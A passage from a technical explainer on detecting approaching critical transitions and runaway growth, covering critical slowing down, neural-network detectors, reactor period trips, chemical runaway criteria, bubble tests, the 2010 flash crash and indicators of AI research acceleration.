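3. Recovery will keep slowing until the multiplier reaches 1.
4. The system will then change abruptly and for the worse.

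It is hard to rule out chance with a single record, and even a dozen may not be enough. Ma and colleagues examined records before twelve transitions: losses of oxygen in the Mediterranean Sea, the ends of ice ages, and upheavals in the building activity of Pueblo societies. Variance rose before nine of them and autocorrelation before seven. If each indicator were as likely to fall as to rise, nine or more rises out of twelve would occur about 7% of the time, and seven or more about 39% of the time.

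A real rise in variance or autocorrelation can have causes other than slower recovery. The variance formula contains σ², so a queue fluctuates more when outside arrivals become more erratic, even if its multiplier stays the same. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) tested this problem in *Echoes Before Collapse*. In half of their simulations a system approached a transition, and in the other half only the noise grew and then subsided. In most of the six systems, rising variance distinguished the two cases no better than chance. Autocorrelation doesn't depend on the size of the noise, but it rises when the noise itself becomes more persistent, for example when outside tasks begin to arrive in waves that last several steps.

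Variance and autocorrelation can also rise when the link between two parts of a system strengthens. Suppose that a planning queue and a coding queue each keep half of any deviation from step to step, that both receive equal independent noise, and that each waiting planning task adds k coding tasks. When k grows from 0.2 to 2, the variance of the coding queue becomes nine times as large and its autocorrelation rises from 0.52 to 0.77. But each queue still keeps half of its own deviation, so the queues are no closer to losing their stability. Such a system is *non-normal*, meaning that a disturbance can grow as it passes from one part to another before it dies out.

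A result that has had no outside review suggests that growing non-normality could cause many false alarms. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a 50-hour study that the IdeaHorizon team's AI research platform carried out under human guidance on simulated systems with ten linked variables. The standard procedure raised an alarm in 94 to 100% of cases when non-normality grew and stability stayed constant, compared with about 3% when non-normality was strong but steady. The proposed mechanism failed in a nonlinear model of interacting species, so it may matter less outside linear models. Only the platform's own reviewer agents and the investigator who guided it had checked the work.

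Recovery can also slow without a transition following. If outside arrivals in the queue with a fold rise from 9 to 24 and stay there, both indicators climb steadily and then level off, and the queue remains stable at 80. During the climb, the data look just like those from a queue whose arrivals will reach 25, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing how far arrivals will rise.

The change at a multiplier of 1 can also be gradual. In a *transcritical* bifurcation, a stable state and an unstable one meet and exchange stability, and the system moves smoothly from the first to the second. In one form of *Hopf* bifurcation, a small oscillation begins and grows gradually. Slowing down precedes these transitions too, so an operator who stops a fleet whenever its indicators rise would also stop it before changes that are gradual and easy to reverse.

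### Transitions without slowing down

Several kinds of dangerous transition occur without any slowing down beforehand, so operators cannot infer from steady indicators alone that a system is safe.

In a *noise-induced* transition, a disturbance carries the system over the threshold while the stable state still exists. With 9 outside tasks per step, the queue stays around 20 and its multiplier is only 0.6, but an accidental batch of 170 tasks pushes it past the threshold of 180. Nearer the fold, ordinary noise can do the same. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the distance from the queue's stable level to the threshold is 26 of the queue's own standard deviations at 9 outside tasks per step, 3.5 at 24, and only about 1.3 at 24.75. A queue that drifts slowly toward the fold will almost certainly cross the threshold before it gets there, while the multiplier is still between 0.9 and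 0.95, so an alarm set to go off at 0.99 would be too late.

In a *rate-induced* transition, conditions change too fast for the system to keep up, although each set of conditions, held constant, would be safe. One example is the "compost bomb", in which microbes in warm soil release heat as they break down carbon. If the air warms slowly, the soil loses carbon as it heats up and stays at a stable temperature. If the air warms quickly, the microbes heat the soil faster than it can lose the heat, and its temperature runs away. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, use this system as a test case, together with a simpler one that shows the mechanism exactly. Without noise, it is

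dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1,

where λ is the external condition. For every fixed λ there is a stable state at x = −λ − 1 and a threshold two units above it, and the system recovers equally fast whatever λ is. Now let λ rise at a constant speed r, and let y = x + λ be the position relative to the moving condition. Then

dy/dt = y² − 1 + r.

If r is below 1, the system trails its stable state by a constant distance. If r stays above 1, the right side of the equation is positive for every y, so the system eventually crosses the threshold. The danger depends on how fast λ changes, not on its value. Recovery slows as r approaches 1, but only while λ is already changing fast, so data from before the acceleration contain no warning.

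Slowing down can also be missing before a *first-order* phase transition, such as the freezing of water. Very clean water can stay liquid well below 0°C until a large enough ice crystal happens to form. Its small fluctuations would slow down only near the temperature at which liquid water becomes unstable, and water normally freezes before it gets that cold. Critical slowing down is characteristic of continuous transitions, so describing a fleet of agents as near a "phase transition" is not enough reason to expect rising autocorrelation.

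### Flickering between two states

When a system has two stable states and the noise is strong, it may jump back and forth between them before it settles in the second one. This *flickering* is a separate warning sign that can appear without slow recovery. For example, a fleet's queue might fill up for an hour, clear, and fill up again the next day. Flickering comes later than slowing down, since the system has already entered the regime that the operators want to avoid. The warning is too late if the controller could damage a machine the first time the system enters that regime.

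Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise flickering in 4,000 simulated series, half of which contained it. The networks distinguished flickering from growing noise far better than variance did in all six test systems, none of which was in the training data. On real data, they recognised flickering in a climate record from Ethiopia and in the body temperature of two dormice about to hibernate, but missed it in two other dormice, perhaps because the temperature spikes were spaced differently from those in the training data. All five records ended in a transition, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the networks would raise false alarms on real data.

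### Records chosen because they ended in collapse

Much of the evidence for early warning signals comes from records that researchers chose because a transition had occurred. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 why this can mislead. They simulated systems whose conditions never changed, so that transitions happened by chance, and examined only the runs that had a transition. The standard indicators gave an unusually high rate of false positives in those runs.

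For example, the queue at 24 outside tasks per step fluctuates around 80 and occasionally exceeds 120 by chance. This usually happens after several high values in a row, which raise both the variance and the autocorrelation of the last window. Most queues under these conditions never escape. Anyone who collects only the ones that do will find rising indicators in many of them, even though none was losing stability.

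Even if variance rises before most transitions, most rises in variance may be harmless, because transitions are rare. Boettiger and Hastings compare inferring a coming transition from such a rise to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a court confuses the probability of the evidence given guilt with the probability of guilt given the evidence.

The remedy is to include records without a transition. In the chick heart experiments, 23 of the 46 records contained a transition, and variance separated these from the rest almost as well as the best method in the comparison, a trained neural network. Ma and colleagues took their harmless data from the earlier parts of records that all ended in a transition. Their test therefore measures how well a method recognises that a transition is close in a system that will have one, which is easier than deciding whether a system will have one at all.

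### Honeybee colonies that died and colonies that survived

Researchers had earlier proposed hive temperature as an early warning signal for honeybee colonies. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) first asked whether slowing down should occur, then whether it would be detectable in realistic data, and finally whether it would distinguish colonies that die from those that survive.

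Slowing down precedes the critical point in all three models of the bee colony. The basic model tracks the bees in the hive and the foragers outside, and the forager death rate rises slowly. At a critical death rate, the colony can no longer sustain itself. The bifurcation is transcritical rather than a fold, so the stable colony size shrinks gradually to zero. The two extended models, one with food stores and one with extra deaths among young bees, behave in the same way.

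Detection was already difficult in simulation. The researchers ran the basic model at ten death rates and checked whether variance and autocorrelation increased from one rate to the next. With a year of data at each rate, they found no lasting significant trend, however often they sampled. Significant trends appeared with about 1,600 days of data at each rate, if they sampled less than 100 days apart. To provide that much data, a real colony whose death rate passed through all ten rates would have to deteriorate over more than 40 years.

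For the third question, the researchers used ten hives in northern Italy from August to November 2018. Five were infested with the *Varroa* mite, and four of those colonies collapsed. The other five received treatment and survived. A sensor in each hive measured the temperature every 20 minutes. The researchers removed the trend, used an expanding window so that each calculation included only data available at the time, and scored each indicator by Kendall's τ. They also tested the trend in the temperature itself, because the mean temperature should fall as a colony weakens.

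| Indicator | AUROC, daily averages | AUROC, every 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they rose in healthy ones too. The mean was a slightly better warning sign. In the model, the colony shrinks before it collapses, so measuring its size should give a warning without any theory of fluctuations. The level of the task queue should also give a warning, because its stable value rises from 20 to 80 as the multiplier rises from 0.6 to 0.9. A monitor that uses more elaborate statistics should therefore have to outperform the mean before anyone trusts those statistics.

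Even the mean was of little practical use. Proverbio and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that best separated infested from healthy hives in the same data, which favours the method. With daily averages, the alarm went off in three of the five infested hives and all five healthy ones. With measurements every 20 minutes, it went off in all ten hives, usually in September or October, when hives cool whether or not the colony is dying.

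With only ten hives, an uninformative indicator would often have an AUROC between 0.3 and 0.7 if each hive contributes one score, so the study can't distinguish a weak signal from none. Infestation and collapse also coincided almost perfectly, so even a high AUROC might only have shown that mites change a hive's temperature.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the poor results. Temperature is an imprecise measure of a colony's strength because bees keep the hive near 35 degrees in summer. In some hives, the temperature stayed level from August to October while the number of bees declined. The fluctuations were also strongly persistent and far from bell-shaped, whereas the standard theory assumes independent noise. Forager deaths may also have increased too quickly. All of these problems could occur in a system run by AI, where a controller may hold the measured quantity steady while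 the underlying state deteriorates.

### Detectors trained on simulated transitions

There are too few records of real collapses to train a neural network, but simulated ones are easy to produce. In 2021, Thomas Bury and colleagues generated random systems of equations, ran them toward different kinds of bifurcation, and trained a network to recognise which kind, if any, was coming. This can work because very different systems behave similarly near the same kind of bifurcation. They recount in a later paper that the network gave useful warnings for real transitions in climate and geological records and in a thermoacoustic experiment, in which heat drives sound waves.

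The 2021 network covered systems that change continuously, while the 2023 network covers five bifurcations in systems that change in steps, as the task queue does. In simulations of five models from heart physiology, ecology, economics and other fields, the 2023 network was better than variance or autocorrelation at distinguishing runs that were approaching a transition from runs that weren't. All three did worse when conditions changed faster. The network also identified the correct bifurcation in 16 of the 23 chick-heart records with a transition. This could help an operator, because a growing oscillation may need a different response from a sudden collapse.

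Such a network can recognise only what resembles its training data. Ma and colleagues tried to avoid this by training on a system's own past transitions. From a few records, they produced thousands of artificial ones with similar statistical properties, then trained networks and simpler classifiers to label data as close to a transition or far from one. The method did better than variance on all six sets of real data. It did better than autocorrelation on four, equally well on the chick hearts and worse on one sediment core. The drawback for fleet operators is that the method needs data from at least one earlier collapse, and the next collapse has to resemble it.

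### TipPFN

Sevinchan and colleagues' detector, TipPFN, combines training on simulations with examples from the system at hand. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with about 210 million parameters, and was trained on about a million simulated tasks. In each task, a small system moved toward a fold, Hopf or transcritical bifurcation, moved only part of the way, or stayed where it was, while a random network of other variables responded to it. TipPFN received some of these variables and had to estimate how far away the bifurcation was.

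This distance is 1 at the starting conditions and 0 at the bifurcation. For a queue that starts at 9 outside tasks per step and loses its stable level at 25, the distance is 0.5 at 17 outside tasks, where the multiplier has risen only from 0.6 to about 0.72. The distance is a better training target than the moment of collapse because that moment also depends on the noise. TipPFN can use complete records from the same system as input examples without further training. Each example includes the distance at every step, which users of a real system have to estimate.

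In the main comparison, TipPFN's mean AUROC over 15 test systems was 0.678 without examples, 0.769 with one and 0.859 with two. Rising variance scored 0.572, and the 2021 network of Bury and colleagues scored 0.613. The harmless simulated cases included systems that approached a bifurcation but stopped short of it, which makes the test harder and more realistic than a comparison with systems at rest. Averages by type of system, calculated from the published scores, show where TipPFN's advantage lies.

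| Test systems | No examples | One example | Two examples | Rising variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 simulated, with a bifurcation | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 4 simulated, rate-induced | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| 3 recorded in hospitals or laboratories | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| All 15 | 0.678 | 0.769 | 0.859 | 0.572 |

TipPFN does best on simulated bifurcations, the kind of transition it was trained on. Without examples, it does no better than chance on rate-induced transitions, which were absent from its training. For a model of the Atlantic Ocean circulation, its AUROC without examples was 0.257, well below the 0.5 expected from chance. It usually rated runs that were about to collapse as safer than harmless ones, which would lead an operator to relax at the wrong time. Two examples raised the AUROC to 0.913.

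The results on recorded data vary just as much. For epileptic seizures, the AUROC was 0.674 without examples, fell to 0.361 with one and rose to 0.816 with two. For a laboratory combustor, it stayed near 0.5 with zero, one or two examples but improved with four, especially when the examples were runs that ended in a transition. For populations of water fleas that researchers slowly starved, it rose from 0.527 to 0.833 with two examples.

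The comparison with variance somewhat favors TipPFN, because only TipPFN receives examples and up to 16 variables at once. Without examples, its lead over variance shrinks from 0.29 to 0.11. Sevinchan and colleagues also chose the best settings for every method using the same data they scored it on. They estimate that this typically adds 0.01 to 0.03 to a score, and advise readers to treat the differences between methods on individual systems as upper limits.

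Sevinchan and colleagues also applied TipPFN to six real records without any examples. For a population of cyanobacteria under increasing light, its estimate of when the collapse would happen was off by about a week. For the end of the ice-free climate millions of years ago, its estimate crossed the warning level only after the transition. The case closest to an engineered control system is the August 1996 blackout in the power grid of western North America. Using less than ten minutes of grid frequency data, TipPFN indicated instability two minutes before the failure became apparent, which could be enough time for automatic protection to disconnect part of the load. However, they tested only this one grid record, which they chose because a blackout followed, so the result doesn't show how often TipPFN would give the same warning on an ordinary day.

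## Runaway growth

A queue that has lost its stable level grows slowly at first, so a detector that recognises the growth early can raise an alarm while the queue is still short. But healthy systems grow too, so the detector has to separate growth that feeds on itself from growth that will stop, and ideally estimate how much time is left before the queue fills up.

### Constant and shrinking doubling times

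A queue with a constant multiplier above 1 grows exponentially, which means that it takes the same time to double whatever its length x. Growth is faster than exponential if the growth rate itself rises with x, as in

dx/dt = 0.1x².

Here x grows by 10% per unit of time when it is 1, by 20% when it is 2 and by 40% when it is 4. Starting from 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which reaches 2 at time 5, 4 at time 7.5 and 8 at time 8.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings occur before time 10, when the solution diverges. A real queue can't become infinite, so the equation must stop describing the system by then, because the system will have run out of memory, money or fuel.

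The equation may stop being accurate much earlier. Suppose that growth slows as x approaches a ceiling of 100:

dx/dt = 0.1x²·(1 − x/100).

| Level of x | Time reached without a ceiling | Time reached with a ceiling of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5.00 | 5.07 |
| 4 | 7.50 | 7.64 |
| 8 | 8.75 | 8.97 |
| 16 | 9.38 | 9.67 |
| 50 | 9.80 | 10.26 |
| 90 | 9.89 | 10.57 |

At time 7.5, the two values of x differ by only about 5%, although one will diverge and the other will level off. In the model with a ceiling, the growth rate rises until x reaches 50, which is half the ceiling. An engineer who sees doubling times shrink can therefore conclude only that any ceiling of this kind is at least twice the current level.

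Measurement errors make even the shrinking hard to see. If each measurement of x has a random error of 5%, a growth rate calculated from two measurements has an error of about 7 percentage points, and a change in the growth rate, calculated from three, has an error of about 12. Without a ceiling, the logarithm of x rises by 0.29 between times 6 and 7 and by 0.41 between times 7 and 8. The difference of 0.12 is no larger than its error, and only two units of time remain. Fitting a curve to more measurements reduces the error, but it also includes older data from when x was barely accelerating.

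A shrinking doubling time doesn't prove feedback. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) adds up the revenue of leading AI companies and finds that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, and the total sped up as Anthropic's share increased. Two companies growing at different constant rates are enough to produce this pattern, though their total can never grow faster than the faster company. The same could happen in a fleet's queue if one type of task multiplies faster than the others, so it helps to measure each type separately.

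### The period trip in nuclear reactors

A nuclear chain reaction works much like the task queue: each fission releases neutrons that cause, on average, a certain number of further fissions. If that multiplier stays above 1, the power P soon grows as P₀·e^(t/T). The *period* T is the time in which the power grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the doubling time is 0.69·T. A *period trip* shuts the reactor down when the period becomes too short:

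1. An instrument counts neutrons, whose number is proportional to the power.
2. A circuit takes the logarithm of the count rate, so that equal percentage increases produce equal steps.
3. A second circuit calculates how fast the logarithm rises, which is 1/T.
4. If T falls below a limit, often a few seconds, control rods drop into the core and absorb neutrons.

A reactor trip based on power alone would react late. Suppose it triggers at 120% of full power and the rods take one second to work. If the period (the time in which power grows by a factor of e) is 5 seconds, power peaks at about 147% of full power, but if the period is half a second, power reaches almost 900%. A trip based on the period can react at any power. A reactor with a 5-second period takes 69 seconds to rise from a millionth of full power to full power, and a period trip can stop the rise near the beginning.

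The period can shorten abruptly. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear after a delay of up to about a minute. While growth depends on these delayed neutrons, a multiplier of 1.001 gives a period of about a minute. Above a multiplier of roughly 1.0065, the other neutrons can sustain the growth alone, and the period soon falls to a tenth of a second or less. In the fatal accident at the SL-1 reactor in Idaho in 1961, the period was about four milliseconds, far too short for any mechanical shutdown.

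At low power, random variation in the neutron count can trigger the trip. A detector that counts 100 neutrons a second has a random error of 10%, so the logarithms of two successive counts typically differ by about 0.14 even when the power is constant. With a period limit of 5 seconds, this variation would trigger the trip in about 8% of seconds. Comparing two ten-second counts almost eliminates these false alarms, but takes 20 seconds.

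Reactor designers know from physics what the growth will look like and which periods are dangerous, but the owners of an agent fleet don't. Although they could easily calculate a period for the queue, a fleet that is working normally may double its queue within minutes after splitting a large job into parts.

### The divergence criterion for chemical reactors

Many chemical reactions release heat, and heat makes them go faster. If the cooling can't keep up, the temperature rises faster and faster. In 1999 Fernanda Strozzi, José-Manuel Zaldívar and others proposed detecting this from the *divergence* of the reactor's equations, which measures whether a small cloud of neighbouring states expands or contracts.

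Consider a tank with a fraction c of its reactant left and a temperature θ:

dc/dt = −k(θ)·c

dθ/dt = B·k(θ)·c − U·(θ − θ₀).

Here k is the reaction rate, which rises with temperature, B is the warming that the full amount of reactant would cause without cooling, and U is the strength of the cooling toward the jacket temperature θ₀. The divergence is the effect of c on its own rate of change plus the effect of θ on its own:

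div = B·k′(θ)·c − k(θ) − U,

where k′ is the increase in k per degree. Suppose that B is 200 degrees, that k doubles every 10 degrees and that the cooling removes 1% of the excess temperature per second. With nearly all the reactant left, the divergence is about 12.9·k − 0.01. If k is 0.0004 per second, this is −0.005, and the cloud shrinks. Ten degrees higher, k is 0.0008 and the divergence is just above zero. From then on, a slightly warmer tank gets further ahead of a slightly cooler one. As the reactant runs out, c falls and the divergence becomes negative again.

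According to Maschio (2003), in *A general criterion to define runaway limits in chemical reactors*, a runaway occurs when the divergence becomes positive on a segment of the reaction path. The criterion covers several types of reaction and needs only temperature measurements. (Kouhili, Vernières-Hassimi and Estel (2022), in *Performance of Runaway Detection in a Batch Reactor Using Thermal Runaway Criteria*, state the sign the other way round, which would label a runaway as safe.)

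Temperature readings alone are enough to estimate the divergence, because the recent temperature history also reflects how much reactant remains. The monitor treats the current reading and a few earlier ones, such as those from 10 and 20 seconds ago, as the coordinates of a point. Successive points enclose a small volume, and the monitor estimates the divergence from the rate at which this volume expands or shrinks. Taking differences between readings amplifies noise, as it does for the reactor period.

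*On-Line runaway detection in batch reactors using chaos theory techniques* (Strozzi, Zaldívar and colleagues) tested the method on simulated temperatures. A European project later built it into a warning system and tried it in laboratory, pilot and industrial reactors, reportedly without false alarms. The original method had to be changed for reactors with more complicated controls. *On the divergence criterion for runaway detection* (Copelli and Torretta, 2014) accounted for the temperature controller and the gradual addition of reactants, and compared the new version with published experiments on two reactions. *A Refined Divergence-based Runaway Detection Criterion for Tubular Reactors* (Andriani, Vianello and Mocellin, 2026) extended the idea to reactors in which the mixture flows through a tube.

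Even so, *An integrated approach for the early detection of runaway reactions* (Ampelli, Casson and Maschio, 2013) identifies the lack of a criterion that separates dangerous from harmless situations as the main obstacle to online detection. One problem is that the divergence adds up the growth rates in all directions. If deviations grow by 1% a second in one direction and shrink by 3% in another, the volume shrinks by about 2% a second, and the criterion misses the growth. This matters little in the tank above, where temperature dominates the sum, but in an agent fleet a few strongly damped quantities could hide a runaway queue.

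### Explosive-root tests for prices

Economists look for price bubbles with a method that needs no equations for the market. They regress each change in a series on its current level:

x(t+1) − x(t) = α + β·x(t) + noise.

The slope β equals the multiplier minus 1. It is 0.1 for the series 100, 110, 121, 133.1, where the changes grow with the level, and 0 for 100, 110, 120, 130, where the changes stay the same. Tests for an *explosive root*, called right-tailed tests, check whether β is above zero by more than chance would explain. Most other tests of this kind look for a β below zero.

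Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published the best-known version in 2015. For each date, it works as follows:

1. Run the regression on every stretch of data that ends on that date and exceeds a minimum length.
2. Divide each estimate of β by its standard error.
3. Keep the largest result.
4. Compare it with a threshold from simulated random walks, in which the true β is zero.

The simulation is necessary because estimates of β from random walks are usually negative. In a single long stretch of a random walk, the ratio in step 2 exceeds −0.07 only 5% of the time, whereas the 5% threshold for an ordinary regression would be 1.65. Keeping the largest of many ratios raises the threshold. The different starting points matter because an earlier boom and collapse in the same stretch looks like a return to the average, which hides the next boom.

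Phillips, Shi and Yu applied the test to the ratio of prices to dividends in the US stock market from 1871 to 2010. The test found the booms that ended in 1929, 1987 and 2000, while an older version with a fixed starting point and a procedure based on CUSUM found far fewer episodes. It also flagged the slump of early 2009, because an accelerating fall is explosive too. There is no agreed list of true bubbles, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from such a record. Harvey and colleagues later showed that the older version raises too many false alarms when the size of the price fluctuations changes over time, and proposed correcting its thresholds by simulation.

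The choice of scale changes what the test detects. The test responds to ordinary exponential growth when applied to a queue's raw length. The logarithm of an exponentially growing queue's length rises by the same amount at every step, so on a logarithmic scale β is positive only if the doubling time shrinks. An operator would use the raw length to get early alarms, or the logarithm if they expect healthy exponential growth.

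### Log-periodic fits and their forecasting record

The physicist Didier Sornette and his collaborators go further and try to predict when a bubble will end. They assume that traders imitate one another, so the growth rate rises with the price, and that the price also oscillates faster and faster. *Log-periodic power-law* fits describe this with one formula:

ln p(t) = A + B·(t_c − t)^m + C·(t_c − t)^m·cos(ω·ln(t_c − t) − φ).

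The price is p, and t_c is the *critical time* at which the bubble should end. *Financial bubbles* (2014) explains that A is the expected logarithm of the price at that time, while B and C set the strength of the acceleration and of the oscillations. With B negative and m between 0 and 1, the price stays finite at t_c but its slope becomes infinite. The frequency ω determines how quickly the oscillations shorten, and φ shifts them in time. If ω is about 9, the time left until t_c halves from each peak to the next, for example from 64 days to 32 and then 16.

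Those three peaks would be enough to calculate t_c, but the result is very sensitive to errors in their dates. If the third peak appears two days late, the predicted end moves from 16 days after that peak's true date to 25 days after it. If the peak appears two days early, the predicted end moves to 9 days after the true date. In practice, the fit uses the whole price curve, but it has seven adjustable quantities. David Brée, Damien Challet and Pier Paolo Peirano found in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (2013) that the quality of the fit depends only weakly on t_c, so very different end dates can fit almost equally well.

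The forecasting record is also disputed. *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market* (2009), from Sornette's group, claims successful predictions for two Chinese stock bubbles, British house prices in 2004, US house prices in 2006 and oil in July 2008. The economists Thomas Lux and J. Barkley Rosser had concluded that the group failed to forecast crashes. According to the paper, they were criticising a separate 2002 forecast, in which the group extrapolated the path of a falling market. Even if that is right, the successes are weak evidence for the method unless we know how many predictions the group made.

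The criteria for a successful forecast are also loose. The forecast in *The Chinese Equity Bubble* (July 2009) allows for either a crash or a gentler end to the bubble, so few outcomes could refute it.

Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) responded to such doubts in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* by announcing forecasts in advance and promising to report every result. By their own account, the Brazilian stock index and gold left their bubble regimes within the predicted windows. A bond index had already slowed just before they published the forecast, and cotton was still rising without a clear change. Two successes out of four are hard to interpret without knowing how often a random window of the same width would contain an apparent regime change. Such a change may also mean little. The price of gold fell after December 2009 but set new records in May 2010 and kept climbing until September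 2011.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash took minutes and involved feedback between programs that each followed a simple rule. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, a mutual fund began selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 pm. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

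A rough calculation shows when such a loop runs away. Suppose each contract the fund sells leads other programs to trade h more. Volume rises by 1 + h contracts, so the fund, which sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, sells another 0.09·(1 + h) contracts a minute later. Its sales grow each minute if this multiplier exceeds 1, which happens when h is above about 10. In one 14-second stretch just after 2:45, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchange disputed the emphasis on a single seller. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London whose misleading orders they blamed for part of the fall.

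The safeguard stopped the loop without predicting anything. A warning would have given traders more time, and a measure called VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading) was supposed to provide one. It assumes that one-sided trading drives away the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell. VPIN is calculated by splitting trading into blocks of equal volume, dividing the difference between purchases and sales in each block by the block's volume, and averaging the results over the most recent blocks, typically 50. A block with 600 purchases and 400 sales counts as 0.2, and a block with 900 purchases and 100 sales counts as 0.8.

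The magazine strategy+business reported that David Easley, one of VPIN's three developers, and his team had calculated that VPIN reached some of its highest readings in recent history an hour before the crash. They made this calculation after the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found instead that VPIN reached its all-time high after the crash, that it predicted short-term volatility poorly, and that any predictive power it had came mainly from a mechanical link with the pace of trading.

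The link can arise because VPIN estimates buying from price changes over short intervals, counting volume mostly as buying when the price rises. When trading is slow, a block may span 25 intervals, and the rises and falls largely cancel. When trading is fast, a block may span only four, and its typical imbalance is two and a half times as large, even if buyers and sellers behave as before. VPIN would therefore rise with the pace of trading, which anyone can measure directly.

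Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, reply that the critics tested a method the developers do not advocate, and that independent research supports the measure. But Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, report that VPIN adds no power to predict volatility beyond current volume and volatility, and that its readings before the crash were not unusually extreme. The lack of added predictive power is a more serious objection than the dispute about the afternoon of the crash, because VPIN, like the fluctuation statistics for beehives, has to outperform simpler measures.

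### AI systems that speed up AI research

AI systems now help develop their successors, so progress in AI could speed up further progress. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety policy with a threshold for this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes three conditions for meeting it. The company must observe or expect two years' worth of progress, at the baseline rate, in one year. Automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling. The trend, if it continues, must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

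On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this assessment uncertain. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expects.

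The main outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

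The benchmark index is roughly logarithmic, so a straight line on it corresponds to exponential growth. If the line becomes twice as steep, the doubling time has halved once, but this is not yet runaway growth in the stronger sense, which requires the line to keep getting steeper.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate when that would happen if staff and computing power did not grow. In their model, each additional point on a similar index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate about 9% per point by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported across 16 index points. At 9%, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain the acceleration. They consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, but also expect the effect per point to be rising.

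More recent self-reports make the answer less clear. According to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier. In the growth model, a doubling of total research productivity would be enough for runaway growth if it came with an improvement of no more than 4.5 index points. If people's work accounts for only a third of the research effort and the rest is mainly computing power, that limit falls to 1.5 points. The self-reports come from informal polls, which can't establish which limit applies.

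Even feedback strong enough to accelerate growth may do so only for a while. Suppose training a model involves two processes of 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only one. A tenfold speed-up reduces the total from 100 hours to 55, but no further speed-up can bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

The early stage is also hard to recognise. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models how much of an improvement carries over from one generation of AI to the next, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. If this factor is 1.2 and a generation takes six months, an extra gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much research the company does within each generation. Progress that is fast for other reasons could easily hide such slow amplification. Zinner notes that Anthropic admits in its filing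 that it did not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

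## Tail explosions

When a queue's multiplier varies at random and is usually below 1, every surge eventually dies out, but a run of multipliers above 1 can make it enormous first. The danger then depends on how quickly surges become rarer as they get larger.

### The tail index

The *tail index* κ measures this. For large x,

P(X > x) ≈ C·x^(−κ),

where C is a constant. If κ is 3, a queue ten times as long is a thousand times rarer. If κ is 1, it is only ten times rarer. The tail of a normal distribution falls faster than any power, so no finite κ describes it.

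An average is finite only if large values become rare fast enough to make up for their size. When κ is 1, queues of 1,000 to 2,000 tasks are half as frequent as queues of 500 to 1,000 but twice as long, so both ranges contribute equally to the mean. Each further doubling adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite. The variance averages squared values, so it needs a higher κ to be finite.

| Tail index | Mean | Variance |
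| --- | --- | --- |
| above 2 | finite | finite |
| above 1, up to 2 | finite | infinite |
| 1 or less | infinite | infinite |

A real record always has a finite mean and variance, even if the true variance is infinite. In that case, the record's standard deviation tends to grow as the record gets longer, so an alarm limit of three standard deviations doesn't settle at a fixed value.

### How a varying multiplier makes heavy tails

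Suppose that the queue's multiplier takes a new random value a(t) at each step, independent of the earlier ones:

x(t+1) = a(t)·x(t) + outside tasks.

The queue settles into a stable long-run distribution if the average of ln a is below zero, under a mild condition on the outside tasks. In 1973 the mathematician Harry Kesten proved that this distribution can have a power-law tail. A short argument gives the index:

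1. Suppose that the long-run probability of a queue above x is C·x^(−κ).
2. When the queue is very long, the few tasks from outside hardly matter. The next queue exceeds x if the present one exceeds x/a.
3. For a given a, the probability of this is C·(x/a)^(−κ), or a^κ times the probability in step 1.
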